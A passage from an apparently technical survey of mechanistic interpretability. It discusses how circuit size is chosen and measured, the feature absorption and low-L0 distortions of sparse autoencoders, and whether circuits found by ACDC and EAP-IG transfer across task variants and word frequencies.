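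The choice of dictionary also changes the number of nodes. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that one SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B has separate features for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and tokens that start with an uppercase "L". A smaller dictionary might have a single feature for both, and the same mechanism would then count as one node instead of two. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that an SAE can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one of the network's features in this way.

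Comparing the sizes of circuits made of different units requires a common measure. The MIB benchmark uses edges, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. A whole component counts as all of its outgoing edges, and one neuron counts as a proportional fraction of them. A first-layer head in Pythia-1.4b has 392 outgoing edges and activation vectors of 2,048 entries, so one neuron would count as about a fifth of an edge. The rule makes sizes comparable, but a circuit of 2,048 scattered neurons is much harder to read than a single head, even if the two have the same weighted size.

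Description length looks like a more principled measure of an explanation's size. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, note that recording which of a network's N parameters are non-zero takes roughly L0 × log N bits, where L0 is the number of non-zero parameters. The position of one weight takes about 23 bits in a network of 10 million parameters and about 30 bits in a network of a billion, so two networks of different sizes can have different description lengths even if they have the same number of non-zero weights. A full description would also need to include the values of the weights and what the parts do.

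None of these measures fully captures what we want from a small explanation. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define compactness as the mental effort a user needs to understand an explanation. They reviewed the formulas that papers use for compactness and found that all of them measure some form of size. Size can be a poor substitute for effort, and a small explanation can also be wrong. For example, the single directions that DAS learns have rank one, the lowest possible, but many of them have effects that the network itself does not produce.

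### How researchers choose a size

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, the edge-removal algorithm behind the copying circuits of the last section. It needs a set of prompts that bring out the behaviour, a matching set that does not, and a threshold τ. It then works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the full network and take one of the edges that lead into the output.
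2. Replace the value this edge carries with its value on the matching prompt.
3. Compare the predictions of the reduced network with those of the full model. If the KL divergence has risen by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Do the same for the other edges into the output, then for the edges into each earlier component.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, their automatic circuit discovery algorithm, on GPT-2 small's ability to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

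The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. When Bayat Makou and colleagues applied ACDC to Pythia-1.4b with a threshold of about 0.0006, the final circuit had a KL divergence of 0.50, roughly 800 times higher, because the algorithm had removed tens of thousands of edges. (The formula in their paper compares the total divergence with τ, but a search under that rule would hardly produce an error this large.)

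The algorithm doesn't set the threshold τ. A higher threshold gives a smaller and less accurate circuit, so researchers run ACDC with many thresholds and plot size against error. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 thresholds for each model, from 0.01 to 0.000001, and picked one from the Pareto front of size and error. The table gives their choices for the copying task. Multiplying the share of edges by the size of the network gives the approximate number of edges kept.

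| Model | Edges in the network | Threshold τ | Share kept | Edges kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 32.9% | 440 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 0.00063 | 12.2% | 1,400 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 0.00025 | 4.3% | 3,500 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 9.4% | 940 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 0.00063 | 2.6% | 2,100 | 0.50 |

The largest model, Pythia-1.4b, has by far the sparsest circuit as a share of edges. Yet that circuit has almost five times as many edges as the one for Pythia-70m, because the network has 60 times as many edges to choose from. Pythia-1b breaks the trend because it has fewer layers and heads than Pythia-410m, and therefore far fewer edges. The circuit for Pythia-1.4b also has twice the KL divergence of the one for Pythia-70m, so its share of edges is smaller partly because the researchers accepted a worse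 match.

Raising or lowering the threshold by one step, a factor of 2.5, made the circuits two to three times smaller or larger. Pythia-1.4b's circuit could have had about 700 to 1,050 edges with the next threshold up, or about 4,200 to 6,300 with the next one down. The main result, that edges found with words of one frequency help almost as much on words of other frequencies, was less sensitive and changed by at most 5.5 percentage points. So a claim about what a circuit does can be fairly robust even when the circuit's size depends largely on the threshold.

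Another approach is to set a faithfulness target and look for the smallest circuit that reaches it. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, which studies how models tell living things from lifeless ones. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should end with a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a word like "storm". They ranked edges with EAP-IG, the gradient-based method, and tested larger and larger sets, starting at 30 edges, until the average faithfulness reached 85%. This took 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B, and between 7% and 13% in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B.

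These figures are easier to compare across models than the ACDC ones because every circuit meets the same standard. But 85% is a convention, and a target of 95% would have given larger circuits and perhaps a different ranking. The method also matters: on the copying task, EAP-IG recovered far less accuracy than ACDC at the same circuit size. A circuit can be small because it is missing edges it needs to perform the task.

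### Why prefer a small explanation?

One reason to prefer a smaller explanation is that people can read it. Another is that a strict size limit leaves less room for parts that a search would keep by accident, for instance because they happened to help on the sampled prompts. A third is that the right units can make an explanation smaller without making it less faithful.

The best-known evidence for this last point comes from Marks and colleagues, who compared feature circuits with neuron circuits and found that the neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to recover just half of the model's performance. They measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because components in the earliest layers mostly respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words. The counts therefore leave out the earliest layers.

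The error nodes make that comparison unfair, but Marks and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. Ablating a few nodes from a feature circuit eliminated the model's performance, even when they left every error node in place. They had to ablate hundreds of neurons to get the same result. This is better evidence for features, because the error nodes could not make up for the loss.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI take a less favourable view of these circuits, writing that the method needs thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a model's behaviour. The two descriptions may differ because they refer to circuits that recover different amounts of the model's performance. Recovering the last part usually takes far more nodes than recovering the first.

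### Training models to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues trained sparse transformers on Python code rather than searching for a small circuit in an ordinary model. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few places, so training is less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

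They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The nodes are much smaller than in most circuit studies. Each node is a single neuron, or a single channel of an attention head or of the residual stream, and each edge is a single non-zero weight. They replaced every node outside the circuit with its mean over ordinary training text, the type of replacement that destroyed the effect of the 67-head circuit for in-context learning.

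Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on the training text. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A neuron in the first layer detects quotation marks, and a second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark. The neurons and attention channels involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit.

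A second circuit shows how such a small explanation can be useful in practice. A sparse model counts opening brackets to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a bracket signal over all the preceding text, and a head in a later layer checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Gao and colleagues realised that an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and a very long list should dilute it, so either should cause mistakes. Both did so in the full model, and long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. Few circuit studies have led to such specific predictions about which inputs would make a model fail.

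However, this circuit is more complex than its simplified form, which has 7 nodes and 4 edges. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified form leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with another 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task. Interpreting each of the three circuits they examined closely took about a day of a researcher's time, including manually removing nodes that the automatic search had failed to prune.

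For a given number of parameters, setting more weights to zero makes a model's circuits smaller but also makes the model less capable, with a higher loss on the training text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the capability of frontier models.

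They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", simple maps that translate one model's activations into the other's. When they changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark after a double one. A similar experiment on when to write a colon had a weaker effect, and they call the results preliminary.

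The parts of a small circuit don't necessarily have clear meanings. Gao and colleagues found that some concepts were still spread over several nodes. A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be interpreted individually, unlike in dense models. It also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so knowing its role in one task may not reveal its role in another.

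### Backup components and shared work

A search for a small circuit tends to remove any part the model can do without when that part is tested. In the earlier example, a network has two parallel routes, and either is enough to produce the right answer. When ACDC tests the last edge of the first route, it removes the edge because the second route still produces the answer and the output barely changes. It then keeps the second route because no substitute is left. The resulting circuit explains only half of the mechanism, which is the kind of failure the completeness test is meant to detect. If ACDC had tested the edges in the opposite order, it would have kept the first route instead. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order changed the results.

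Real models have such backups, like the heads that took over from the name movers in the IOI study. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who called this kind of compensation the Hydra effect, and Dutta and colleagues (2024), who found several routes in Llama-2 7B that write the answer in parallel. A circuit that omits the backups may describe an undisturbed run well but lead to wrong predictions about what happens after an ablation. Someone who disabled that circuit to remove a behaviour could find that the behaviour survives.

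Ablating the circuit and leaving everything else intact tests whether ACDC overlooked a second route that works entirely on its own. In the copying task, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the others, so ACDC had not overlooked such a route. The test can't rule out a backup that shares some edges with the circuit, because ablating the circuit would disable the backup too.

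In the copying circuits, it is also hard to separate essential edges from accidental ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC under five conditions, with words of four frequency ranges and a mixture. Only 1 to 2% of the edges that appeared under just one condition were stable when the search was repeated with new words. However, the core of edges that appeared under all five conditions recovered only 14 to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy on its own, with the lowest figure for the largest model. The edges outside the core are therefore not all noise. Many of them can replace one another, so a circuit needs some of them but no particular ones.

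Features can share work in the same way. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for SAE features that distinguish the default assistant of Gemma-3-4B-IT from the characters it plays. At layer 9 they found four features that each bring the assistant back when amplified. Amplifying one of them, for example, makes the model describe what playing a character would feel like instead of playing it. If any one of the four were enough to produce the assistant in ordinary use, ablating them one at a time would have no effect, and a method that scores each feature separately would discard all four. Marks and colleagues choose features by their separate effects, so their circuits could miss this kind of shared work. Amplifying a feature avoids the problem, but it shows what the feature can do, not how much the model normally relies on it.

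Grouping redundant parts shortens an explanation without losing the behaviour. Gao and colleagues did this by hand for a few nodes of the bracket circuit, deleting the duplicates and strengthening a remaining node to compensate. They warn that nodes that look redundant on one task may do different things elsewhere.

### When the limit on size distorts the features

In a circuit search, too much pressure towards sparsity removes parts. In an SAE it can change what the parts mean.

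The word "short" starts with "S", so an SAE with a separate feature for each concept would have two features active on it. The SAE can be sparser by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and keeping the "starts with S" feature silent whenever the "short" feature is active. The reconstruction is just as good, with one active feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

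Chanin and colleagues trained the SAEs in their toy experiments with a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths. If both concepts have strength 1 and their directions are at right angles, separate features incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points along both directions needs a strength of only √2, so its penalty is about 1.41 and training favours the merged version. In a toy model with four concepts, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently. When one concept could occur only together with another, the SAE learned a general feature with an exception, as in the example of "short".

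The same thing happens in language models. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B has a feature that looks like a good detector of tokens starting with "S", but it does not activate on "short". Another feature, which responds to variants of the word "short", activates instead. Ablating this second feature hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other feature did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from this feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in all of the several hundred language model SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not eliminate it.

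A feature circuit built from prompts without the word "short" could therefore include the general feature, pass its tests and still fail on "short". On any single prompt, the explanation looks simpler than it would with separate features. But a correct description of the general feature would have to list all its exceptions, and there may be many.

A related problem is that an SAE can learn the wrong features if it is allowed too few per token. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on toy data whose true features they knew. The simplest case had five features, with two active on average, and one feature tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 (average number of active features) of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the SAE's directions for the other four features each included some of that feature's direction, even though training had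 started from the correct solution. When they reversed the correlation, the four directions included a negative amount of it.

This happens because an SAE with too few active features has to leave something out. If "French" and "poetry" often occur together and the SAE can use only one of them, mixing a little of the missing concept into the feature it uses reduces the average error. An L0 that is too high also mixes features, but in a larger toy model it left many of them correct, while an L0 that was too low affected all of them.

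Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. This is less certain than the toy results because nobody knows the true features of a language model, or whether it has a definite set of them. They instead judge L0 indirectly, by the similarity between the directions in a dictionary. In the toy model this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B, the L0 it indicated was also the one at which SAE features were most useful for detecting known concepts.

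### Scoring the whole curve

Any single circuit size is a partly arbitrary choice, so Mueller and colleagues propose comparing methods by their whole curve of faithfulness against size. The two areas in the MIB benchmark are meant for this comparison. A method then doesn't gain from a lucky threshold, and researchers don't have to agree in advance on how small a circuit should be.

Researchers who average faithfulness over circuit sizes have to agree on how much each size should count. Suppose that method A finds circuits with a faithfulness of 0.80 at 1% of the edges, 0.85 at 10% and 1 at 100%, while method B reaches 0.20, 0.95 and 1. If we connect the points with straight lines and average over the percentage of edges, A scores 0.92 and B scores 0.94. B scores higher despite its low faithfulness at 1% because it leads between 10% and 100%, which is almost the whole axis. If every tenfold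 increase in size counts equally, A scores 0.88 and B scores 0.78. Someone who wants a circuit small enough to read would prefer A, but the first average ranks B higher.

The usual curve for SAEs plots reconstruction error against L0, but a worse dictionary can have a better curve. In the larger toy model of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 11 of 50 features were active on average. They limited two SAEs to five active features, letting one learn its own features and giving the other the true ones. The SAE that learned its own features mixed the concepts together, yet its average squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the SAE with the true features. The true dictionary had the higher error at every L0 they tested below 11, so a researcher who relied on this part of the curve would reject the correct features.

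## Does the explanation hold on inputs it was not built from?

An explanation can fit the data it came from and still be wrong about other text. Generality is how far it holds beyond that data, and what researchers find depends on the kind of new input they try.

The easiest test uses new samples of the same kind, such as IOI prompts with the same sentence templates but other names. Most circuit studies include this test by holding back some prompts, and circuits usually pass. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their copying experiment with new words of the same frequency, each model's circuits were on average 99 to 102% as accurate on the new sample as on the sample they were built from.

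Variants of the task are a harder test of the explanation. "When Person X and Person Y went to the store, Person X gave an apple to Person" follows the same logic as the prompt about Mary and John, but has letters in place of names. Other variants can change the sentence structure or add people.

A stronger test uses inputs outside the original distribution, such as lists much longer than any the researchers used. The model may make mistakes on these inputs, and a good explanation should predict those mistakes.

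### The transfer test

Suppose a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.6 on a new variant. It may describe that variant badly, or 0.6 may be about the best that any circuit of its size can do there. To tell these apart, researchers need a circuit built for the new variant as a comparison. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, carried out this test on a large scale. For two variants i and j, it works as follows:

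1. Find one circuit on prompts of variant i and another on prompts of variant j, with the same method and the same number of edges.
2. Measure the faithfulness of both circuits on held-out prompts of variant j.
3. Subtract the score of i's circuit from the score of j's own circuit. The result is the shortfall.
4. Compare the shortfall with a noise floor. If it is larger, the transfer from i to j has failed.
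5. Repeat the test in the other direction, from j to i.

The noise floor is an estimate of how much a score varies by chance. Rai and colleagues drew two random samples, with replacement, from a variant's 200 test prompts and measured the difference between the scores of the variant's own circuit on the two samples. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the floor. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points of faithfulness. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' floors.

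The test only makes sense if the model can do both variants of the task. GPT-2 small, for instance, gets none of the addition problems right, so Rai and colleagues left it out of the addition tests. They also dropped one pair because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored almost the same with and without its components ablated. The faithfulness formula divides by the difference between those two scores. Because that difference was near zero, the noise floor rose to about 122 points, higher than any possible shortfall.

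### Circuits for variants of one task

Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks and tested them on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tasks were IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt says which box each object is in, then asks what one box contains. For example, it might put a key in box D and a rose in box C, and end with "Box D contains the". Each pair of variants differed in one respect, such as the number of people or boxes, the word order, or the kind of label. The researchers found the circuits with EAP-IG, the gradient-based method, and always kept 5% of the model's edges.

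| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. One of the largest failures was in entity binding on Qwen2.5, with eight objects in eight boxes. The task variants differed only in which box the last sentence mentioned. The circuit for questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.80 on its own prompts but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth box, where the eighth-box circuit scored 0.93. (The paper's text gives the first circuit's score on its own prompts as 0.93, but the full results table has 0.80.)

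The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence that a model handles two variants differently. Replacing names with letters in IOI caused failures in both directions in all three models, with shortfalls of 8 to 27 points. But the transferred circuits kept a faithfulness of 0.56 to 0.79, so the two variants must share much of their mechanism. The variants also differ in more than the names, because the letter prompts end in the word "Person" and the model has to supply only the letter.

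The 86 pairs that transferred one way are harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest two readings: one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or the two may be distinct and partly overlap. Their figures are also consistent with the search having found a poor circuit for one of the variants in some pairs. In GPT-2 small, the circuit from IOI prompts that mention the indirect object first had a faithfulness of just 0.59 on its own prompts. The circuit from prompts that mention the subject first scored 0.85 both on its own prompts and on passive sentences, where the circuit built from passive sentences scored only 0.52. If another variant's circuit describes a variant better than its own circuit does, the problem probably lies in the search. The noise floor doesn't cover this, because it accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for how the circuits might differ if the researchers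 ran the search again.

The pass mark is also only a lower bound, so a circuit that overshoots the full model passes. On Qwen2.5, the circuit for eight boxes had a faithfulness of 1.98 on prompts with two boxes, which means it favored the right answer about twice as strongly as the model did, relative to the ablated baseline. This counts as a successful transfer, even though the circuit describes the model badly. A circuit can also fail despite closely matching the model. In one of the seven two-way failures, between questions about the third and the eighth box on Qwen2.5, the transferred circuit scored 0.96 on the third-box prompts. It failed because the variant's own circuit scored 1.08, although 0.96 is closer to 1.

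Of the 136 pairs, 101 come from entity binding, and many variants appear in several pairs. So the total of 43 is mostly a result about entity binding, and it does not measure the share of all task variants that have a common mechanism.

### Circuits for words of different frequency

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed much less between conditions. In their copying task, all the words in a prompt come from the same range of frequencies in the training data, and the researchers matched word length across the ranges. In each of five Pythia models, they ran three circuit searches for each of four frequency ranges and three for a mixture, which produced 75 circuits.

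The circuits differ by word frequency. In Pythia-1.4b, the circuits for the rarest words kept 3.2% of the edges, and those for the most common words kept 2.5%. Two circuits for the same frequency range also overlapped slightly more than two for different ranges. From these results alone, a researcher could easily have concluded that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

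Edges that appeared in only one condition improved accuracy almost everywhere, which suggests that their effect is not specific to that condition. In Pythia-1.4b, adding them to the edges common to all five conditions raised accuracy by 0.76 on the words they came from and by 0.73 on the others. The gain on the other words was 81% of the gain on the original words in the smallest model and 93 to 97% in the rest. The edges common to all five conditions were not enough alone, but those found in at least three closed 99% or more of the gap to the full circuits in every model above 70 million parameters.

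In a separate experiment that did not depend on circuits, the researchers patched the residual stream from the end of one prompt into a run on another, then checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate was practically the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency range.

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a fixed table it had memorised. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads disrupted copying and ablating MLP blocks disrupted the memorised answers, which confirmed that the rules used different parts of the model.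 In the researchers' usual analysis of these six models, circuits transferred almost perfectly between samples of the same rule, but the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

They also repeated the main experiment on subject-verb agreement, with similar results. Edges specific to one frequency range gave 94 to 99% as much benefit on the other ranges as on their own. Pythia-410m was the only model with a statistically reliable advantage on the range its circuits came from, at 1.9 percentage points.

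### Why the two studies disagree

One study suggests that circuits often fail on close variants of their own task, and the other that circuits with different edges are interchangeable. The studies disagree mostly because the researchers varied different things. Changing word frequency replaces the words but leaves everything else in place, so the answer stays at the same distance from the end of the prompt. Asking about another box changes where in the prompt the model has to find the answer, and adding a third person to an IOI prompt gives the model another candidate to rule out. Either change could plausibly require other heads.

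The two studies' results agree where their tasks are most alike. All nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs transferred in both directions on sequence completion, which is nearly the same task as copying.

The discovery method probably matters less. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC for their main results but repeated the frequency comparison with EAP-IG, which selected quite different edges. Circuits still had an advantage of at most 4.6 percentage points on their own words at any size. Nobody has run ACDC on Rai and colleagues' variants, so EAP-IG may still add failures of its own there.

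A circuit's result depends partly on how it is scored. Rai and colleagues measured the logit difference, so a circuit that weakens the preference for the right answer loses points even if that answer still scores highest. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly counted right answers, so such a circuit could lose nothing. But their circuits had to rank the right word above every other word in the vocabulary, whereas Rai and colleagues compared the right answer only with one or more chosen wrong answers.

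The two teams also summarised their results differently. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own words. Circuits from the two lower frequency ranges were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but those from the two higher ranges were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. A shortfall that large would be well above most of Rai and colleagues' noise floors, so they would probably have recorded a one-way transfer.

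Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for more common words. In the agreement task, where rarer words did not have larger circuits, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Size can't explain Rai and colleagues' one-way transfers, because all their circuits had the same number of edges.

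### Overlapping parts are weak evidence

In both studies, the Jaccard similarity between two circuits' edges was a poor guide to whether the circuits transfer, so it does not replace the transfer test. Jaccard similarity, the usual measure of edge overlap, is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three had a similarity of only 0.36, yet each was as faithful on the other's problems as the circuit built for those problems. Two IOI circuits in the same model, one for prompts with three people and one for prompts with an extra sentence in the middle, had a higher similarity of 0.47, but neither was faithful on the other's prompts.

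Across all 136 pairs, the median similarity was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. These values can't be interpreted without a baseline, such as the similarity between two circuits built from separate halves of the *same* variant's prompts. That similarity was 0.58, so most of the difference between circuits for different variants would appear even if the variant stayed the same.

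High overlap does not guarantee a shared mechanism either, because a head can be part of two circuits and do different things in each. Franco and colleagues (2026), cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that the same IOI head can carry quite different signals in different sentence templates while keeping its general role.

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) uses similarity between circuits to study how well the model itself generalises. The idea is that a model that has really learned to add should add in the same way whatever the length of the numbers. If it needs a different procedure for each length, it will eventually fail on a length for which it has none. Models with stable circuits should therefore generalise well.

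Sun avoids having to choose a circuit size by giving every edge a score:

c(e) = the average change in the performance measure when edge e is ablated

A soft circuit is the complete list of edge scores. To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks all the edges by score in each and calculates Spearman's correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. A model is stable on a task if the average correlation between pairs of subtasks stays above a chosen value for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers.

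In the main case study, Gemma-2-2B added two numbers of one to eight digits each, with each of the 64 combinations of lengths treated as a subtask. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks fell into about five groups, such as problems where both numbers have the same length and problems where the first is longer. Addition gives the same result in either order, so a model that had learned this should treat a long number plus a short one like a short number plus a long one. Gemma's soft circuits differed between the two orders, and its accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points in some cases.

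Another case study shows that stability is not always desirable. Putting brackets around part of an expression such as "not True" doesn't change its value, but Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, used measurably different soft circuits with and without brackets, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added them. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer, so the model should treat expressions with and without brackets differently, and it did.

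These results make stability a plausible warning sign for uneven performance. They don't establish that the model uses different mechanisms, because Sun never ran one subtask's circuit on another. Spearman's correlation also gives every edge the same weight. Gemma-2-2B has more than 79,000 edges in this analysis. If most of them hardly matter for addition, the correlation depends largely on their ordering.

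Sun accepts that different soft circuits may carry out the same algorithm, but defends the measure by arguing that a model that duplicates its mechanisms has a longer description and should be expected to generalise less well. That argument concerns how good the model is, so researchers still have to test an explanation on longer numbers to find out whether it holds for them.

### Outside the original distribution

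A circuit can leave out heads that produce the same output on every prompt used to build it, because a matched replacement supplies that output anyway. On a new kind of prompt, such a head may produce a different output, and the circuit then fails even though its earlier score was accurate on the original prompts.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on strings of balanced brackets and on code completion, then simplified the models' internal representations with standard tools such as dimensionality reduction and clustering. The simplified models closely matched the originals on data like the training data, but matched them less well on inputs with new structure. Sometimes a simplified model failed on new inputs that the original handled. It also sometimes did better than the original, which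 is just as much of an error in a description of the original.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging evidence in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One of their methods intervenes on the model to check whether it is computing the variable that, according to the explanation, it needs. The other reads the variable's value from the activations and bases the prediction on that. On unfamiliar inputs, both predicted correctness better than methods based on features with no known causal role.

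The two results are compatible. Friedman and colleagues tested whether a simplified model could reproduce what the original does, so it had to capture how the original handles the new inputs. To predict errors, it can be enough to notice that the usual mechanism has stopped working, even if nobody knows what the model is doing instead. Gao and colleagues went further with the bracket-counting circuit described in the last section and predicted which kinds of input would cause mistakes.

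### One circuit for a task, a group of prompts or a single prompt

When a circuit fails on a variant, the obvious remedy is to include that variant in the data and search again. This makes the explanation more general, at the cost of a larger circuit. Consider the circuits for the first and the eighth box on Qwen2.5. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.41, and each has 5% of the model's edges. If two circuits of equal size n have similarity J, the number of edges found in either is

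2n / (1 + J)

which here is 1.42n, or about 7.1% of the model. Adding the other six positions would increase it further.

A researcher can instead keep the size fixed and let the search choose the edges that matter most on average. The circuit stays small but may merge several mechanisms with no sign of this in the score. Rai and colleagues showed that this can happen even with two unrelated tasks. The circuit can also lose a mechanism that only a few prompts use, because averaging makes its edges look unimportant.

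Narrowing the data has the opposite effect, and the narrowest data set is a single prompt. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for circuits that explain how a model answers one particular question. The question doesn't have to fit a template, so the method can be used on items from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The paper reports that, on average, 1.3% of a model's edges recover about 60% of its behaviour on an MMLU question.

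They first had to change the faithfulness measure. The usual ratio divides by the difference between the model's score on the real question and its score on a corrupted version, and for a single question that difference can be tiny. In one of their examples, the score is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The model scored −0.04 on the question and −0.16 on the corrupted version, while the circuit scored 0.10. The usual formula gives 0.26 / 0.12, or about 2.2. Wu and Barez use this instead:

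NDF = 1 − min(|m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(corrupted)|, 1)

Here m(G) is the full model's score, m(C) is the circuit's score, and NDF stands for normalised deviation faithfulness. The circuit's score differs from the model's by 0.14, which is more than 0.12, so its NDF is 0. NDF always lies between 0 and 1 and penalises overshooting the model's score as much as falling short of it, so it would have avoided the odd results on the box prompts above.

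Searching for a circuit is also noisier with one prompt than with many. On IOI in GPT-2 small, with 1,000 edges, the standard method produced query circuits that recovered less than half of the model's performance on the prompt each was built from. A single circuit for the whole task, with the same number of edges, recovered about 65% over the data set. Wu and Barez attribute this partly to gradient noise, which averages out over many prompts. On astronomy questions from MMLU, the standard method needed about a quarter of all edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to do better than randomly chosen edges.

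A circuit found on a paraphrase of a question is sometimes faithful on the original question even when the circuit found on the original is not. Best-of-N sampling therefore uses paraphrases to generate several candidate circuits and keeps the best one. Most of the gain in sparsity on MMLU comes from this step.

Researchers can test a task circuit on held-out prompts, but a query circuit makes no claim about other prompts, so they lose this way of checking the result. They also report the same score they used to select the circuit. The more candidates they try, the more likely one is to come close to the model's score on that question by luck. Testing the chosen circuit on paraphrases that weren't used in the selection would help, since a circuit that fails when the question is reworded explains very little.

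A query circuit can also be hard to read. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 1.3% of the edges is about 5,000 edges, which is a lot to explain one answer.

Between these extremes, researchers can build one circuit for each group of similar prompts. Rai and colleagues score every edge on every prompt, group prompts with similar scores into clusters, and search for a circuit for each cluster. The method needs no variant labels. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, all of the IOI prompts and 87 to 99% of the entity-binding prompts landed in a cluster dominated by their own variant. In four of the seven pairs, the resulting circuits clearly divided the variants between them.

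For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. For these experiments, the researchers also set the number of clusters to the number of variants, a number that someone with an unfamiliar data set would not know. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, which seems right, and each boundary still needs a transfer test.

### What supports a general claim?

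*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi et al., 2026) argues that interpretability papers often claim more than their evidence supports. It sorts claims using Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. Observing activations supports claims about association, such as that a head is active when a name is repeated. Interventions such as ablation and patching support claims about how a change affects some measure on average over a set of prompts. Counterfactual claims, about what the model would have done on one particular prompt under an intervention nobody carried out, are mostly impossible to verify without more controlled data.

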